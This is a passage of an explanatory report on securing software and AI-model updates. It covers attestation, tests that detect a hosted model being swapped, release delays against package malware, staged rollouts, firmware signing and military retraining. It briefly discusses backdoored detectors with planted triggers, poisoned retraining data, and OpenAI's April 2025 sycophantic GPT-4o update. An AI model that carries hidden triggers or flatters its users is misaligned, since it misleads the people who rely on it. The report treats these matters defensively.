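Customers still have to trust the hardware and, in this case, Apple's software on the phone, which does the checking. A bad version can also enter the log, and it is harmless only if someone notices it in time. Because the log keeps its old entries, the phone must also refuse old versions with known flaws. Otherwise, an attacker could return a server to one of them.

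For the supplier's language model, the measurement would have to include the weights and the system prompt as well as the program. A hash is enough, so the provider would not have to reveal the weights. If a laboratory that had tested the model published the same hash, customers could confirm that they were using the tested version. None of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offers outsiders any such check.

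Lost speed is not a convincing reason for a provider to refuse attestation. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model with 8 billion weights on an NVIDIA H100 GPU, with and without the protected mode that attestation requires. With 64 requests at a time, the protected server produced 2.9% less text per second, and users waited 79 milliseconds for the first token instead of 68. With a single request, it produced 15.4% less text per second. A busy provider would be closer to the first case. The test covered only one small model on one GPU, so a large model spread over many GPUs could lose more speed. Cai and colleagues consider adoption the main obstacle, since providers need suitable hardware and have to be willing to offer attestation.

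### Testing a hosted model from outside

Without attestation, a customer can only test the model's replies. Most researchers in this area have been looking for providers that secretly use a cheaper model. The same tests could in principle reveal that an intruder has replaced the model or that the provider has gone back to an old version.

Asking a model what it is does not work well. When Cai and colleagues asked models for details such as their size, fewer than 5% of the answers were right, and a system prompt could make a model claim to be a different one. Standard benchmarks are not much better, because different versions can score almost the same. On one large set of questions, Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% and a quantized version scored 77.84%. A dishonest provider could also recognise the benchmark questions and send only those to the real model.

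Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared whole sets of replies. The customer sends the same prompts many times to the provider and to a trusted copy of the model, and calculates how different the two sets are:

D = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are replies from the provider, y and y′ are replies from the trusted copy, and k measures how similar two replies are, for instance by counting the positions where their tokens match. If both sets come from the same model, replies should be as similar between the sets as within them, so D should be close to zero. To test whether a larger value could be due to chance, the customer repeatedly pools the two sets, splits them at random, and counts how often D is at least as large.

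With an average of 10 replies per prompt, the test typically detected a changed model 77.4% of the time. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, and 11 gave replies that differed from those of Meta's own weights. The providers may have quantized the model or changed it in some other way, possibly without telling anyone, but the differences alone don't show that they cheated.

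The test becomes much weaker if the provider replaces the model only some of the time. Cai and colleagues mixed replies from an original model and a quantized one. When 20% came from the quantized model, the test flagged the mixture no more often than it would flag an honest provider. They also trained programs to tell the two kinds of reply apart, but these were right only about half the time, which is about as good as guessing.

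Other methods do better when the replacement is a quite different model. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied shadow APIs, unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the official service is unavailable. They checked 24 models sold by three of these services with LLMmap, a program that sends chosen questions and compares the replies with those of known models. For 11 of them, the replies matched a different model from the one on sale. The "GPT-5" sold by two of the services most resembled GLM-4-9B, a far smaller model.

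Zhang and colleagues checked how reliable these results were by testing three honest services and three dishonest ones they set up themselves. LLMmap wrongly flagged the honest services 3% of the time and missed 5% of the substitutions. Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged them 4.67% of the time and missed 18.67% of the substitutions. Real services may be harder to judge, since the team knew which substitutions it had made and tried only three.

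A correct fingerprint also doesn't guarantee normal behaviour. LLMmap correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, but the model's accuracy on a set of medical exam questions was about 37% at the resellers and 83.82% at Google's official service. The cause of the difference is unknown.

### The hardest change to detect

The most sensitive of these tests is also the newest. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, look for individual replies that the claimed model would have been unlikely to write. The customer runs their own copy of the model and calculates a score for each reply:

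z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

For each token, s is its surprisal (negative log probability) under the claimed model, H is the average surprisal the model would give a token at that point, and σ² is the variance. Combining these over the whole reply gives a score that is near 0 if the claimed model wrote it and often much higher if another model did.

An honest provider may use settings that make all its replies more or less surprising. The test therefore first adjusts the temperature, which controls how random the replies are, until the scores centre on zero. It then counts the replies that still score above 3. The customer sets the limit for this count by running the model under 16 to 19 ordinary combinations of settings. In one experiment, the test raised an alarm if more than 7 of 200 replies scored above 3.

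Mei and colleagues at TokenRhythm Technologies tested 26 services that appeared honest, and the test wrongly flagged each of them at most 6.9% of the time. They then simulated providers that replaced 10% of the replies. The table shows how often the test detected this from 200 requests when the provider claimed to be running the model Qwen3.8-27B. The long replies also used each provider's own default settings.

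| What replaced the model in 10% of replies | Detected, short replies | Detected, long replies |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an unrelated model | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| The previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| The previous release, from its developer | 42% | 0% |

On the short replies, versions of Model Equality Testing and another older test detected none of the substitutions in the main comparison. One round of the new test costs less than 16 US cents in fees and takes at most about eight minutes on a GPU.

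The last row matters most for update security because it resembles a rollback attack on a hosted model. The test also handled this substitution worst. With long replies from the developer's own platform, the test never detected more than 7% of cases, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the replies replaced. Mei and colleagues did not test a provider that had switched entirely to the old release, so we can't tell from these figures how detectable a complete rollback would be.

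The test can also flag a provider for harmless reasons. It flagged one provider in 79% of rounds with short replies and 99% with long ones, because that provider openly adds its own system prompt. When Mei and colleagues left some common settings out of the preparation, the test flagged the developer's own service 26.9% of the time. Customers need a copy of the weights to run the test, so they cannot use it on models whose developers keep the weights secret.

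None of these tests is likely to find a backdoor, because the customer's prompts would not contain the trigger.

The supplier could improve its chances by choosing a language model with public weights for its inspection reports. It could then test the provider regularly with real report requests that the provider can't recognise as a test, and ask about any alarm. If a wrong report could cause serious harm, the supplier would be safer choosing a provider that offers attestation, or running the model on its own computers and verifying the weights each time they load.

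## Should an update be installed at once?

Even if a drone verifies that version 43 is genuine, complete and the newest release, the update can still be bad, because the supplier may have made a mistake or an attacker may have got into the build before signing. Users who install a release immediately close the flaws it fixes, but they run it before anyone has had time to find out what else it does. If they wait, they may learn of a problem from others, but attackers can exploit the unfixed flaws in the meantime.

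The simplest way to wait is a release delay, a rule against installing a version until it has been public for a set time. Many developers call this a cooldown, a name that *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* (2025) credits to William Woodruff. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice itself to 2019, when the update tool Renovate added a delay. Renovate did so because npm let publishers withdraw a package within 72 hours, which could break the builds of anyone already using it. Developers of package tools added most of the newer delays in 2025 and 2026 to keep out malware.

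### A one-day delay against real attacks

The table shows how a 24-hour delay in installing updates would have affected eight attacks. Seven are described above, and the other is an attack on elementary-data, a Python package for monitoring data.

| Attack | How long users could receive the malicious version | Would a one-day delay have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 1 hour 44 minutes on PyPI | Yes |
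| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 40 minutes to 3 hours (accounts differ) | Yes |
| Axios | About 3 hours | Yes |
| Telnyx | 3 hours 42 minutes | Yes |
| elementary-data | 11 hours 25 minutes | Yes |
| Tensorlake | Unknown; researchers detected it in about 11 minutes | Probably |
| Amazon Q | About a week | No |
| Notepad++ | About six months, with pauses | No |

The Axios attack lasted about three hours, according to Datadog Security Labs (00:21 to 03:25 UTC) and Techzine's *Axios supply chain attack victim posts postmortem to prevent a repeat*. OpenAI's signing workflow installed the malicious version during that time, so a one-day delay in installing updates would have kept it out.

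Detecting a malicious package protects nobody until the registry removes it. *Malicious code in elementary-data (PyPI)* (OSV, 2026), an entry in a public database of flaws and malware, has a publication time 34 minutes after the upload, but the package stayed available until the next morning. In the Telnyx case, PyPI received the first report after 1 hour 45 minutes and quarantined the package 1 hour 57 minutes later (PyPI, 2026). Mishcon de Reya reports that npm removed the Tensorlake release after it was quickly detected, but doesn't give the removal time.

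A delay would have done little to protect Notepad++ users, because the attackers chose so few targets that hardly anyone could have noticed the malicious installer. A delay also needs a trustworthy release date. A registry records when each version arrived, but the Notepad++ updater relied on an unsigned file, and the attackers could have changed any release date in it.

### How many malicious releases does a delay keep out?

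In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) reconstructed 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 in which someone used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. Waiting a day to install new releases would have kept out 36 of them, and waiting seven days would have kept out 40. The removal time of the other release is unknown. Since none of those 40 stayed online longer than 2.5 days, waiting three days would have kept them all out too.

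These were well-known attacks, which people may have caught unusually fast. Santos-Grueiro also looked at 4,229 malicious npm versions, using the time until a security advisory was published to estimate how long each version stayed online. By that measure, a one-day delay would have blocked 76% of them and a seven-day delay 83%. The true shares could be higher, because npm may remove a package before anyone publishes the advisory.

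Delays block a smaller share of attacks when the sample includes slower ones. *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense*, an informal review of 21 widely reported incidents, estimates that a seven-day delay would have blocked 11. The 21 include the SolarWinds attack, which lasted about nine months, and two others that lasted about two months each. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* warns that waiting does little against dormant backdoors, compromised build systems or sabotage by a maintainer. An attacker who expects a three-day delay can also program the malware to do nothing for four days.

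The JavaScript package manager pnpm can refuse a release whose provenance is weaker than that of an earlier release. In Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction, this rule would have stopped all five releases that outlasted the one-day delay, so the delay and the rule together would have kept out all 41. The rule flags 17 releases, but the attackers could have got 15 of them past it by adding provenance of their own.

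The provenance rule also blocks security fixes. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, pnpm could not install 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages with the rule on. In 14 cases the cause was semver 6.3.1, a security fix that a maintainer had published by hand. A team that uses the rule needs someone to review what it blocks, and should exempt exact versions instead of whole packages.

### What does waiting cost?

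Most users already wait much longer than a day without meaning to. *Insecure Ingredients?* (2025) found that more than 76% of web domains had not updated the JavaScript packages bundled into their pages after 16 weeks. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) cites earlier work which found that for 96% of downloads with known flaws, a fixed version was already available.

*A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) examined Maven, the main registry for Java. When a fix came out before the flaw was publicly announced, most projects did not use the extra time. Most of the delay came before anyone opened an issue or a pull request. The few projects that let GitHub's Dependabot tool propose every new version adopted fixes fastest, but they may also have been more careful in other ways. A typical project would probably get fixes sooner than it does now if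 it installed updates automatically, even with a three-day delay.

A team that normally installs fixes within hours loses more by waiting, so security fixes need an exception. Dependabot's default three-day delay doesn't apply to them. An independent advisory should confirm that a release is a security fix, because an attacker can describe malware as an urgent fix. Even a genuine project can publish malware as a fix by mistake, as Ultralytics did with its second malicious release.

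These studies measure how much malware a delay keeps out or how late fixes arrive. They don't count the break-ins that exploit known flaws during a delay, so they can't establish how long the delay should be. One to three days seems reasonable for routine updates, since it would have stopped most of the short-lived attacks and adds little to the time fixes usually take to arrive.

### Who looks while everyone waits?

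If everyone waits a day and nobody examines the release, they will all install the same malware a day later. In the attacks above, many people did not wait. Tanaka and colleagues studied 1,462 popular GitHub projects that used Dependabot and found that only 135 had set a delay by the end of April 2026. Of the parts of those projects that had a general delay, 64.3% set it to seven days.

Waiting is becoming the default. GitHub has given Dependabot a three-day delay, and *package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that Renovate's recommended settings include three days for npm packages. Since version 11, pnpm has waited one day by default, but it installs a newer release if no older one fits the request. Users who want a strict rule have to set the delay themselves.

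*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that people who wait to install updates use everyone else as unpaid testers. In a forum discussion of the essay, a commenter who says he wrote the original post on cooldowns replies that cooldowns rely on security companies, which are paid to find malware quickly. As an example, he says the malware in LiteLLM was found by scanning, not by victims.

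Scanners can examine a package as soon as it is public, even if nobody has installed it, so many quick discoveries would probably still happen if everyone delayed updates. Researchers found the Tensorlake malware within minutes, and a researcher at a security company reported the October attack. But the March attack on LiteLLM came to light when the malware disrupted a user's computer. If everyone waited, malware that people notice only through its effects would reach most users at about the same time.

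The essay proposes an upload queue in the registry itself. Scanners and volunteers could examine a new version for a few days before the registry offered it to everyone. Debian already makes packages wait two to ten days before they enter its testing distribution. A queue would also protect someone who installs a package by hand, outside a project with a delay in its settings.

During the wait, the registry could ask all the maintainers whether they expected the release. The Axios attacker replaced the e-mail address on the stolen account, so the registry would need contact details that an attacker couldn't change. It would also need people to approve urgent fixes before the wait ends, as Debian's security team does.

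*Pinning Is Futile* (2025) considers having the maintainers of a few central packages inspect updates. They would pin each dependency to an exact version, audit new versions and then update promptly, so that thousands of projects that rely on their packages would benefit without repeating the audits.

### Ten drones, then a hundred, then all

The drones' supplier can use a release delay for the packages that go into its own build. A delay doesn't help with the finished detector, because only the fleet uses it. If all 1,000 drones wait a day before installing version 42, the supplier will know no more about it than it did at release.

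In a staged rollout, some drones install the update first. The supplier sends version 42 to 10 drones on Monday, then widens the release to 100 on Tuesday and all 1,000 on Wednesday if nothing has gone wrong. A fault that stops a drone from starting would show up in the first 10, and the other 990 could still fly.

The supplier needs a larger first group to catch a rarer fault. Suppose a fault affects 10 of the 1,000 drones. If the supplier chooses which drones to update first at random, the chance that at least one affected drone is included is about 10% for a group of ten and 65% for a group of a hundred. If the first ten fly without trouble, the supplier can be 95% confident only that a fault affects less than about 26% of the fleet. If the first hundred fly without trouble, that limit drops to about 3%. These estimates are too optimistic if the first drones all have the same camera or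 fly in the same weather.

A backdoor may not show up in any group. The saboteur has no reason to hang up a yellow tag during the rollout, and adding more drones or days would not help if no drone encounters a tag.

Staging also leaves drones on the old version. If each drone makes one flight a day, the plan above means 990 flights with version 41 on Monday and 900 on Tuesday, each of which could end at the cable that version 41 misses. The supplier can compare this risk with the risk of a bad release. The following figures are invented:

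- One flight in 5,000 with version 41 hits a cable. The 1,890 flights would then cause an average of 0.38 collisions.
- One release in 50 has a fault that crashes every drone on its first flight. Releasing to all drones at once would then cause an average of 20 crashes per release, and starting with ten would cause 0.2.

Staging is clearly better here, with an average loss of about 0.6 drones instead of 20. But if a saboteur is steering drones towards such cables and one flight in 50 with version 41 ends in a collision, the supplier would lose about 38 drones by staging the update. It should then update the whole fleet at once or, better, keep the drones away from power lines until they have version 42, which makes a slow rollout much safer.

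### Two updates that reached too many people

In July 2024, CrowdStrike was already releasing its detection program in stages, but it sent detection data to all customers at once. Microsoft estimated that one faulty data file affected 8.5 million Windows devices. CrowdStrike later found that the file relied on 21 input values, but the program supplied only 20. The automatic check before release missed the mismatch, and the program tried to read the 21st value without checking that it existed. Earlier files of the same type had worked because they did not use that value.

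The machines crashed almost immediately, so sending the file to a small group first would have revealed the fault within minutes. Customers who had chosen to stay a version behind were not protected, because that choice applied only to the program. Withdrawing the file helped only machines that had not yet received it. Many of the others could not run long enough to download a correction, and technicians had to repair them individually. CrowdStrike added the missing check and said it would release detection data in stages too and give customers more control over when they received it. The drones' supplier should likewise release maps, thresholds and settings in stages, as well as weights.

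OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows that a trial on a small group can miss a fault even when it appears in everyday use. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users then, according to OpenAI. The trial users had seemed to like the update, but people often enjoy flattery, so a larger trial that measured the same thing might have been just as misleading. OpenAI also had no test for sycophancy and no rule that expert testers' doubts could stop a release. It said afterwards that it would block launches over behavioural problems even when the measurements looked good, and would add an optional trial phase for interested users.

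OpenAI could restore the old model in about a day because it controlled the servers the model ran on. A drone supplier cannot count on reversing an update that fast, since some drones may be out of contact for weeks. Releasing an update to a small group first therefore matters more for devices than for a hosted model.

### Returning to an old version safely

A supplier that forbids rollbacks can still undo a bad release by issuing the old version under a higher number. With TUF, a higher number on the targets file is enough. If the updater compares the detector's own version numbers, the supplier can renumber the detector instead. For example, if version 43 mistakes shadows for pylons, the supplier can package version 42's weights as version 44 and sign the new package. The drones will accept version 44 and still refuse the original version 42 package.

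The maintainers of the JavaScript library uuid did something similar with a security fix in 2026. They had published version 13.0.1 by hand, and pnpm's provenance rule blocked it. Five days later they released the fix again as 13.0.2 through their approved workflow, and pnpm accepted it, so users didn't have to switch the rule off.

Before releasing version 44, the supplier has to test the old weights with the program, maps and settings that the drones now use, since any of these may have changed. Restoring the old weights also brings back every fault that version 43 had fixed, so operators need a warning about those faults.

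If the drones wait a day before installing any update, they will spend another day on version 43, so the supplier needs an emergency exception to the delay. An attacker would want to use that exception too. One safeguard is to require all three holders of the targets keys to sign an emergency release, instead of the usual two.

### When revocation causes the outage

If the supplier suspects that someone has stolen a signing key, it can revoke the key, which tells devices to stop trusting it. Revocation also affects genuine software signed with the same key, so OpenAI delayed revoking its Mac certificate after the Axios attack. The delay gave its programs time to update through their built-in updaters. OpenAI warned that versions older than the replacements might stop working after 8 May.

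The drones could have a worse outage if they check the detector's signature each time they load it. Once the key was revoked, version 42 would fail that check, and every drone would be unable to fly after its next restart, even though nobody had tampered with the detector's weights.

To avoid this, the supplier should first send out the new public key and a new signature for the existing detector. It should wait until the drones report that they have both before revoking the old key. Practising this once a year with a few drones would show whether the process works before the supplier needs it. If only one release is bad, the supplier can block it by its hash without revoking the key.

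The slower order leaves a thief more time to use the stolen key, and the drones have no second check like Apple's notarization. If the supplier finds a malicious detector signed with the stolen key, it should tell operators to land their drones and should revoke the key at once, even if technicians then have to visit every site to get the fleet flying again.

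## What is different about vehicles, drones and medical devices?

A supplier can usually repair a failed server update remotely, but it may have to send a technician to repair a drone or a heart monitor. These devices can spend months without a connection, often have weak processors, and may stay in use long after the supplier has stopped supporting them. NIST notes that owners may rarely or never update a device's firmware, the built-in software that starts and runs the hardware. A thief or an enemy soldier can also take the device and open it.

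The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has a design for updating small devices called SUIT (Software Updates for Internet of Things). *A Firmware Update Architecture for Internet of Things* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2021) presents the design as advice, not as a binding standard. An update consists of an image, which is the new software, and a manifest, which is signed metadata about the update. The design works best for images between a few kilobytes and several megabytes, so a supplier that ships a 4 GB model has to work out storage and download time itself.

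### Protections inside the device

The supplier can write the drone's trust anchor, a public key, into the main chip at the factory, in memory that nobody can change afterwards. The key isn't secret, so a thief who reads it out of a stolen drone gains nothing.

SUIT also allows very weak devices to use a symmetric key, a secret that both creates and checks an authentication code. This takes less computing, but if all 1,000 drones share the secret, a thief who extracts it from one can make updates that the other 999 will accept. Giving each drone its own secret prevents this, but the supplier then needs a server that can use all 1,000 secrets. Uptane warns that a break-in at such a server could force a manufacturer to replace the keys in every vehicle.

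A key that nobody can change has to remain safe for as long as the drone is in service. Quantum computers may eventually work out the private key behind a common type of signature. In 2021, Moran and colleagues estimated that, in the worst case, this could happen by about 2030. For start-up code that the supplier can never replace, they recommend signatures based on hash functions, which should withstand such an attack.

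With the key in place, the drone can verify its software each time it starts:

1. The chip runs a small program called the bootloader.
2. The bootloader reads the manifest stored beside the firmware and checks its signature with the fixed key.
3. It hashes the firmware and compares the result with the manifest.
4. If they match, it starts the firmware, which checks the next program in the same way before starting it.

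This check stops a thief who rewrites the drone's storage and puts the drone back, but it may not stop one who replaces the main chip. *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates in Internet of Things* leaves attacks through physical access out of its list of threats, so a supplier whose drones work in hostile places has to assess physical attacks separately.

A second storage slot can protect a device from a failed installation. If the battery dies while a drone is overwriting its only copy of the firmware, the drone may never start again. A drone with two slots can keep version 41 in one while it writes version 42 to the other. It switches to version 42 only when that version is complete and verified, and the bootloader returns to version 41 if the new version doesn't start.

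Storing two copies of a 4 GB model takes 8 GB. SUIT also allows an option that needs less storage, a small recovery program that can only fetch and install an update. That is enough for a drone on the ground, but a heart monitor in recovery mode can't monitor its patient. A manifest can reduce the risk by specifying when and how the device installs an update. It could require a machine to shut down the equipment it controls first, or a monitor to wait until a nurse confirms that no patient is connected.

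A drone's bootloader can easily detect when a new version of the detector fails to start, but not when it starts normally and recognises nothing. The drone should therefore test the new detector on a few stored pictures with known answers before discarding the old version.

To prevent rollbacks, each manifest has a sequence number, and the device refuses any manifest whose number is lower than the highest it has stored. The supplier has to keep this counter where a thief cannot set it back, for instance in on-chip fuses that can each be changed only once. The counter can also make the older version in the second storage slot unusable. If a drone raises the counter to 42 as soon as it installs version 42, and that version fails, it will refuse to go back to version 41 and have nothing left to run. The drone should raise the counter only after version 42 has passed its tests.

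Expiry dates need a clock that an attacker can't control. A drone without a network connection could take the time from GPS, but Uptane advises against this because attackers often fake civilian GPS signals. The drone's internal clock can also stop, so if the drone has spent two years in a warehouse with a flat battery, its clock may be two years slow. The drone can correct part of the error using the creation date in any newly signed file, because the true time can't be earlier than that date if the supplier's clock was right.

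### An update on a memory stick

For devices without an internet connection, SUIT lets the supplier bundle the manifest and the image into one file that a technician can carry to them. The signature protects this file as it would a download.

A genuine but outdated file is a harder problem. Suppose a drone has been in storage since version 38, and a technician brings version 41 on a memory stick. The signature is valid and the version number is higher than 38, so the counter accepts the update. The drone then takes off with the detector that misses the cable, although version 42 has been available for months.

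An expiry date stops this if the drone's clock is right. Otherwise, Moran and colleagues suggest that the device show the user the date and ask them to confirm it, since people generally know what day it is. They recommend an online confirmation instead if the user is the attacker.

The drone doesn't have to be online to learn the newest version number. It could display a random number, which the technician sends to the supplier by phone. The supplier's server would sign a short reply containing that number and the newest version number, and the technician would enter the reply into the drone. An attacker couldn't reuse an old reply, because the drone chooses a different random number every time. The technician needs a phone signal only for this exchange, and can bring the 4 GB update file from the office.

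Expiry dates become a problem when support ends. SUIT allows the bootloader to reuse an update's manifest for its start-up check. If the bootloader also enforced the manifest's expiry date, a heart monitor whose manufacturer had closed years earlier could fail to start once its last manifest expired. Moran and colleagues say the last valid firmware should have no expiry date.

That keeps the monitor running but doesn't provide further fixes. The IETF's architecture mentions the need for critical fixes after a supplier goes out of business, but largely leaves others to arrange them. A supplier could deposit its signing keys and source code with a trusted third party, though this would give attackers a reason to target that party. For an AI model, the deposit should also include the training data and test pictures, because without them a successor could sign a new detector but would have trouble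 making a good one.

### Do these protections cover the weights?

A drone can verify all its firmware and still load altered weights. Whether a device that follows the published advice would detect this depends on where the weights are stored. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017) is the draft of what became NIST Special Publication 800-193 in 2018. Under the draft, devices should protect their firmware and critical data, detect any damage to them, and restore them afterwards. The guidelines apply to the platform, meaning the hardware and the firmware needed to start and run it. The operating system, the applications and the data they handle count as software, which is outside the draft's scope.

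| Where the weights are | Does the NIST draft cover them? | Does a SUIT manifest cover them? |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the firmware image | Yes, as part of the code | Yes |
| In separate storage that the firmware reads | Only if they count as critical data | If the supplier lists them |
| In a file that an application opens | No | If the supplier lists them |

The middle row is debatable. Regenscheid describes critical data mainly as the settings and policies a device needs to stay secure, and admits that the term is hard to define precisely. Weights have several of the characteristics he lists, since they survive a restart, change how the device behaves, and must be valid for it to work properly. But they lack another, because they don't help protect or repair the firmware. A manufacturer could therefore choose not to treat weights as critical data and still claim to have followed the guidelines.

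A detector large enough to need an operating system falls in the last row. If a supplier relied on the NIST guidelines alone, its drone would automatically restore damaged firmware but still fly with damaged weights. A SUIT manifest can cover any kind of data, including settings, so the supplier should list the weights, maps and thresholds in one and have the detector program check it when loading them.

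### Who decides what a device runs?

Under SUIT, the company that writes an update hands it to the device operator, the organisation that manages the fleet from day to day, and the operator decides when to send it out. Moran and colleagues count it as an attack if anyone else, even the manufacturer, changes a device's behaviour without the approval of its owner or operator. Their example is an update that removes a feature on which the owner, perhaps without the manufacturer's knowledge, has built a safety system.

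A device can enforce the owner's approval by requiring two signatures, one from the author of the update and one from whoever has judged it fit for use. A hospital could hold the second key for its heart monitors. This would stop unapproved updates, but it would leave the monitors unprotected if the hospital took months to approve a security fix. The hospital would also have to test each new version of a model on recordings from its own patients.

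In 2025, the Norwegian public transport company Ruter tested how much control manufacturers had over its buses. It took a new electric bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and an older one from the Dutch company VDL into a mountain, away from outside signals. Ruter reported that Yutong could reach the Yutong bus over the mobile network for updates and diagnostics, and had access to the control system for the battery and power supply. The VDL bus could not receive updates over the air.

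The test showed that Yutong had remote access to the buses. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory use it to stop a bus or make it unusable, but did not report that Yutong had ever done so. The fear is reasonable, because a manufacturer that can install any software can install harmful software. An intruder who breaks into the manufacturer's systems could do the same, and a government could order the manufacturer to do it. Many other connected vehicles have the same weakness. Ruter could remove the access by disconnecting its buses from the mobile network, but it would then need another way to deliver updates. If each update needed a second signature, from Ruter, it could keep the connection and refuse updates it had not approved.

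Owners of the F-35, the American fighter aircraft that several European air forces fly, worry that updates might not arrive. In March 2025, after the United States suspended military aid to Ukraine, European politicians and commentators asked whether it could also switch off its allies' F-35s. The Pentagon's F-35 office said there was no kill switch, and there is no public evidence of one.

The operators' dependence on the United States for spare parts, software and mission data is much better established. Mission data are the files that help the aircraft recognise enemy radars and other threats. An F-35 cut off from these supplies could still fly, but it would recognise threats less reliably as the enemy changed its equipment, and would become harder to maintain as spare parts ran out. It is not publicly known how long an air force could manage. In February 2026, the Dutch state secretary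 for defence, Gijs Tuinman, said the F-35's software could be jailbroken like an iPhone, but offered no technical details. Even if he is right, an air force would still need the intelligence, specialists and test equipment to produce new mission data. A second signature doesn't help here either, since it lets an owner refuse updates but not make them.

### The attack on Russia's drone firmware

A volunteer group called Russian Hackers for the Front makes "1001", a modified firmware for drones from the Chinese company DJI. DJI opposes military use of its products and has stopped selling to both Russia and Ukraine. The modified firmware removes DJI's flight limits and makes the drones harder to detect, so DJI no longer controls what those drones run. The firmware is not an AI model, but a supplier could deliver one, such as a new detector, in much the same way.

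The group does not publish the firmware. Service centres install it from special laptops, called terminals, which receive new versions from the group's servers. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* reports that in July 2025 unidentified hackers broke into those servers, displayed false messages on the terminals and shut the system down. The group told the service centres to disconnect their terminals.

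This account comes from the group itself, which had little reason to invent an embarrassing failure. The group feared that the attackers might have added a backdoor to the firmware, but thought this very unlikely. Shakirov reports in *Hackers Disrupt Russia’s Drone Weaponization Network* that the group later checked the firmware installed in the week before the attack and found no changes. Nobody outside the group has confirmed this, and an intruder could have had access for longer than a week.

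Shakirov estimates that the stoppage prevented 500 to 560 conversions a day. He bases this on the group's own totals, which rose from 100,000 drones in August 2024 to 200,000 in March 2025 and 250,000 at the end of May. At least one analyst considers such figures impossible to verify. A one-week stoppage at that rate would have delayed about 3,500 to 3,900 conversions, but the service centres could have caught up later, and other modified firmware was available. The Record later described the interruption as brief. The published accounts do not report that already converted drones stopped flying.

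Ukrainian military intelligence has claimed that an earlier attack, on servers Russian forces used to modify DJI drones, had a larger effect. According to Kyiv Post, the agency said that a friend-or-foe identification system had failed and that Russian troops had lost access to their drones. This is one side's account of its own success in a war, so it is weak evidence that attacking an update server can disable drones in the field.

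The group had supplied its firmware only through terminals to try to keep it away from civilians and Ukrainians. This let one break-in halt more than 400 service centres. The centres might have been able to continue without the servers if each terminal had held a signed copy of the last good version and verified its own software at start-up.

### Retraining while the enemy jams the link

In a war, the enemy tries to make a model's training out of date. If a military drone has learned to recognise a certain vehicle, the enemy will change how the vehicle looks. The operators then need a new model quickly, but the enemy may be jamming the radio links that would carry it.

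*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, compares this with the contest over radio and radar in the Second World War. The advantage went to the side that was quicker to notice that the enemy had defeated a device, withdraw it and issue a replacement. For AI, the report estimates that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks, training people to use it takes weeks, and distributing new software takes hours. It doesn't estimate how long it takes to notice a problem, because that depends on luck, spot checks and statistical alerts.

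If these estimates are right, a faster update channel is seldom the most urgent need. Jamming could make distribution take days instead of hours, but a courier with a memory stick could still deliver a model in less time than most teams need to develop one. The military would gain more by having people regularly compare the model's output with what was there.

Another option is to prepare spare models. Zhang and colleagues examined a version in which the developers divide the training data, train a separate model on each part and deploy one. If the enemy obtains that model's weights, for instance from a captured drone, the operators switch to another model. The team concluded that this usually does more harm than good, because each model learns from less data and is easier to fool.

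Their experiments also suggest that a replacement may not help much. They attacked a simple image classifier that was normally right 73% of the time. An attacker who knew everything about it reduced this to 8%, and one who had neither its training data nor its design reduced it to 18%, so a replacement unfamiliar to the attacker could still be fooled. The classifier was small and the pictures simple, so the numbers will not carry over to a military system. The team also considers such attacks harder to carry out in the field than academic research implies, and expects combining several kinds of sensor to make them harder still.

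Spare models are more useful against ordinary changes, such as snow or a new paint scheme, which developers can prepare for. An enemy who captured a drone would get every spare model it carried, so the drone should store them encrypted. When the operators need one, they could send its short decryption key, which is much easier to get through a jammed link than a whole model.

Hurried retraining also gives the enemy an opportunity to tamper with the model. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, warns that an adversary can manipulate the data used to retrain a model after deployment. Battlefield pictures show what the enemy chooses to put there, so the enemy could use marked decoys to plant a trigger like the yellow tags. An emergency release should therefore skip as little testing as possible, and should always pass a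 test on a fixed set of trusted pictures that includes the older targets.

### Go on, restrict or stop?

When a drone's last timestamp expires, it means only that the drone might be missing an update. An enemy with a jammer could ground the fleet if every drone stopped at this point, or keep it on a faulty version indefinitely if every drone carried on as before. The drones should therefore give up only the tasks that an outdated model makes dangerous. The supplier has to decide in advance which tasks those are and put the rule in the signed software, because it can't send a new rule to a drone it can't reach.

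The National Academies recommend monitors that check an AI component while it runs and "take appropriate action" if its performance falls. The right action depends on what happens when the equipment stops. The table lists some reasonable choices for equipment that cannot confirm it is up to date but has passed all its other checks.

| Equipment | What stopping would cause | A reasonable response |
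|---|---|---|
| Inspection drone on the ground | A late inspection | Fly, but not near power lines |
| Inspection drone in the air | A forced landing | Return to base, then apply the restriction |
| Bus with automatic braking | Stranded passengers | Warn the driver and drive more slowly |
| Heart monitor with an AI warning system | An unwatched patient | Keep the basic alarms and mark the AI's warnings as possibly outdated |
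| Military drone under jamming | A cheap victory for the jammer | Continue reconnaissance, but have a person confirm every target |

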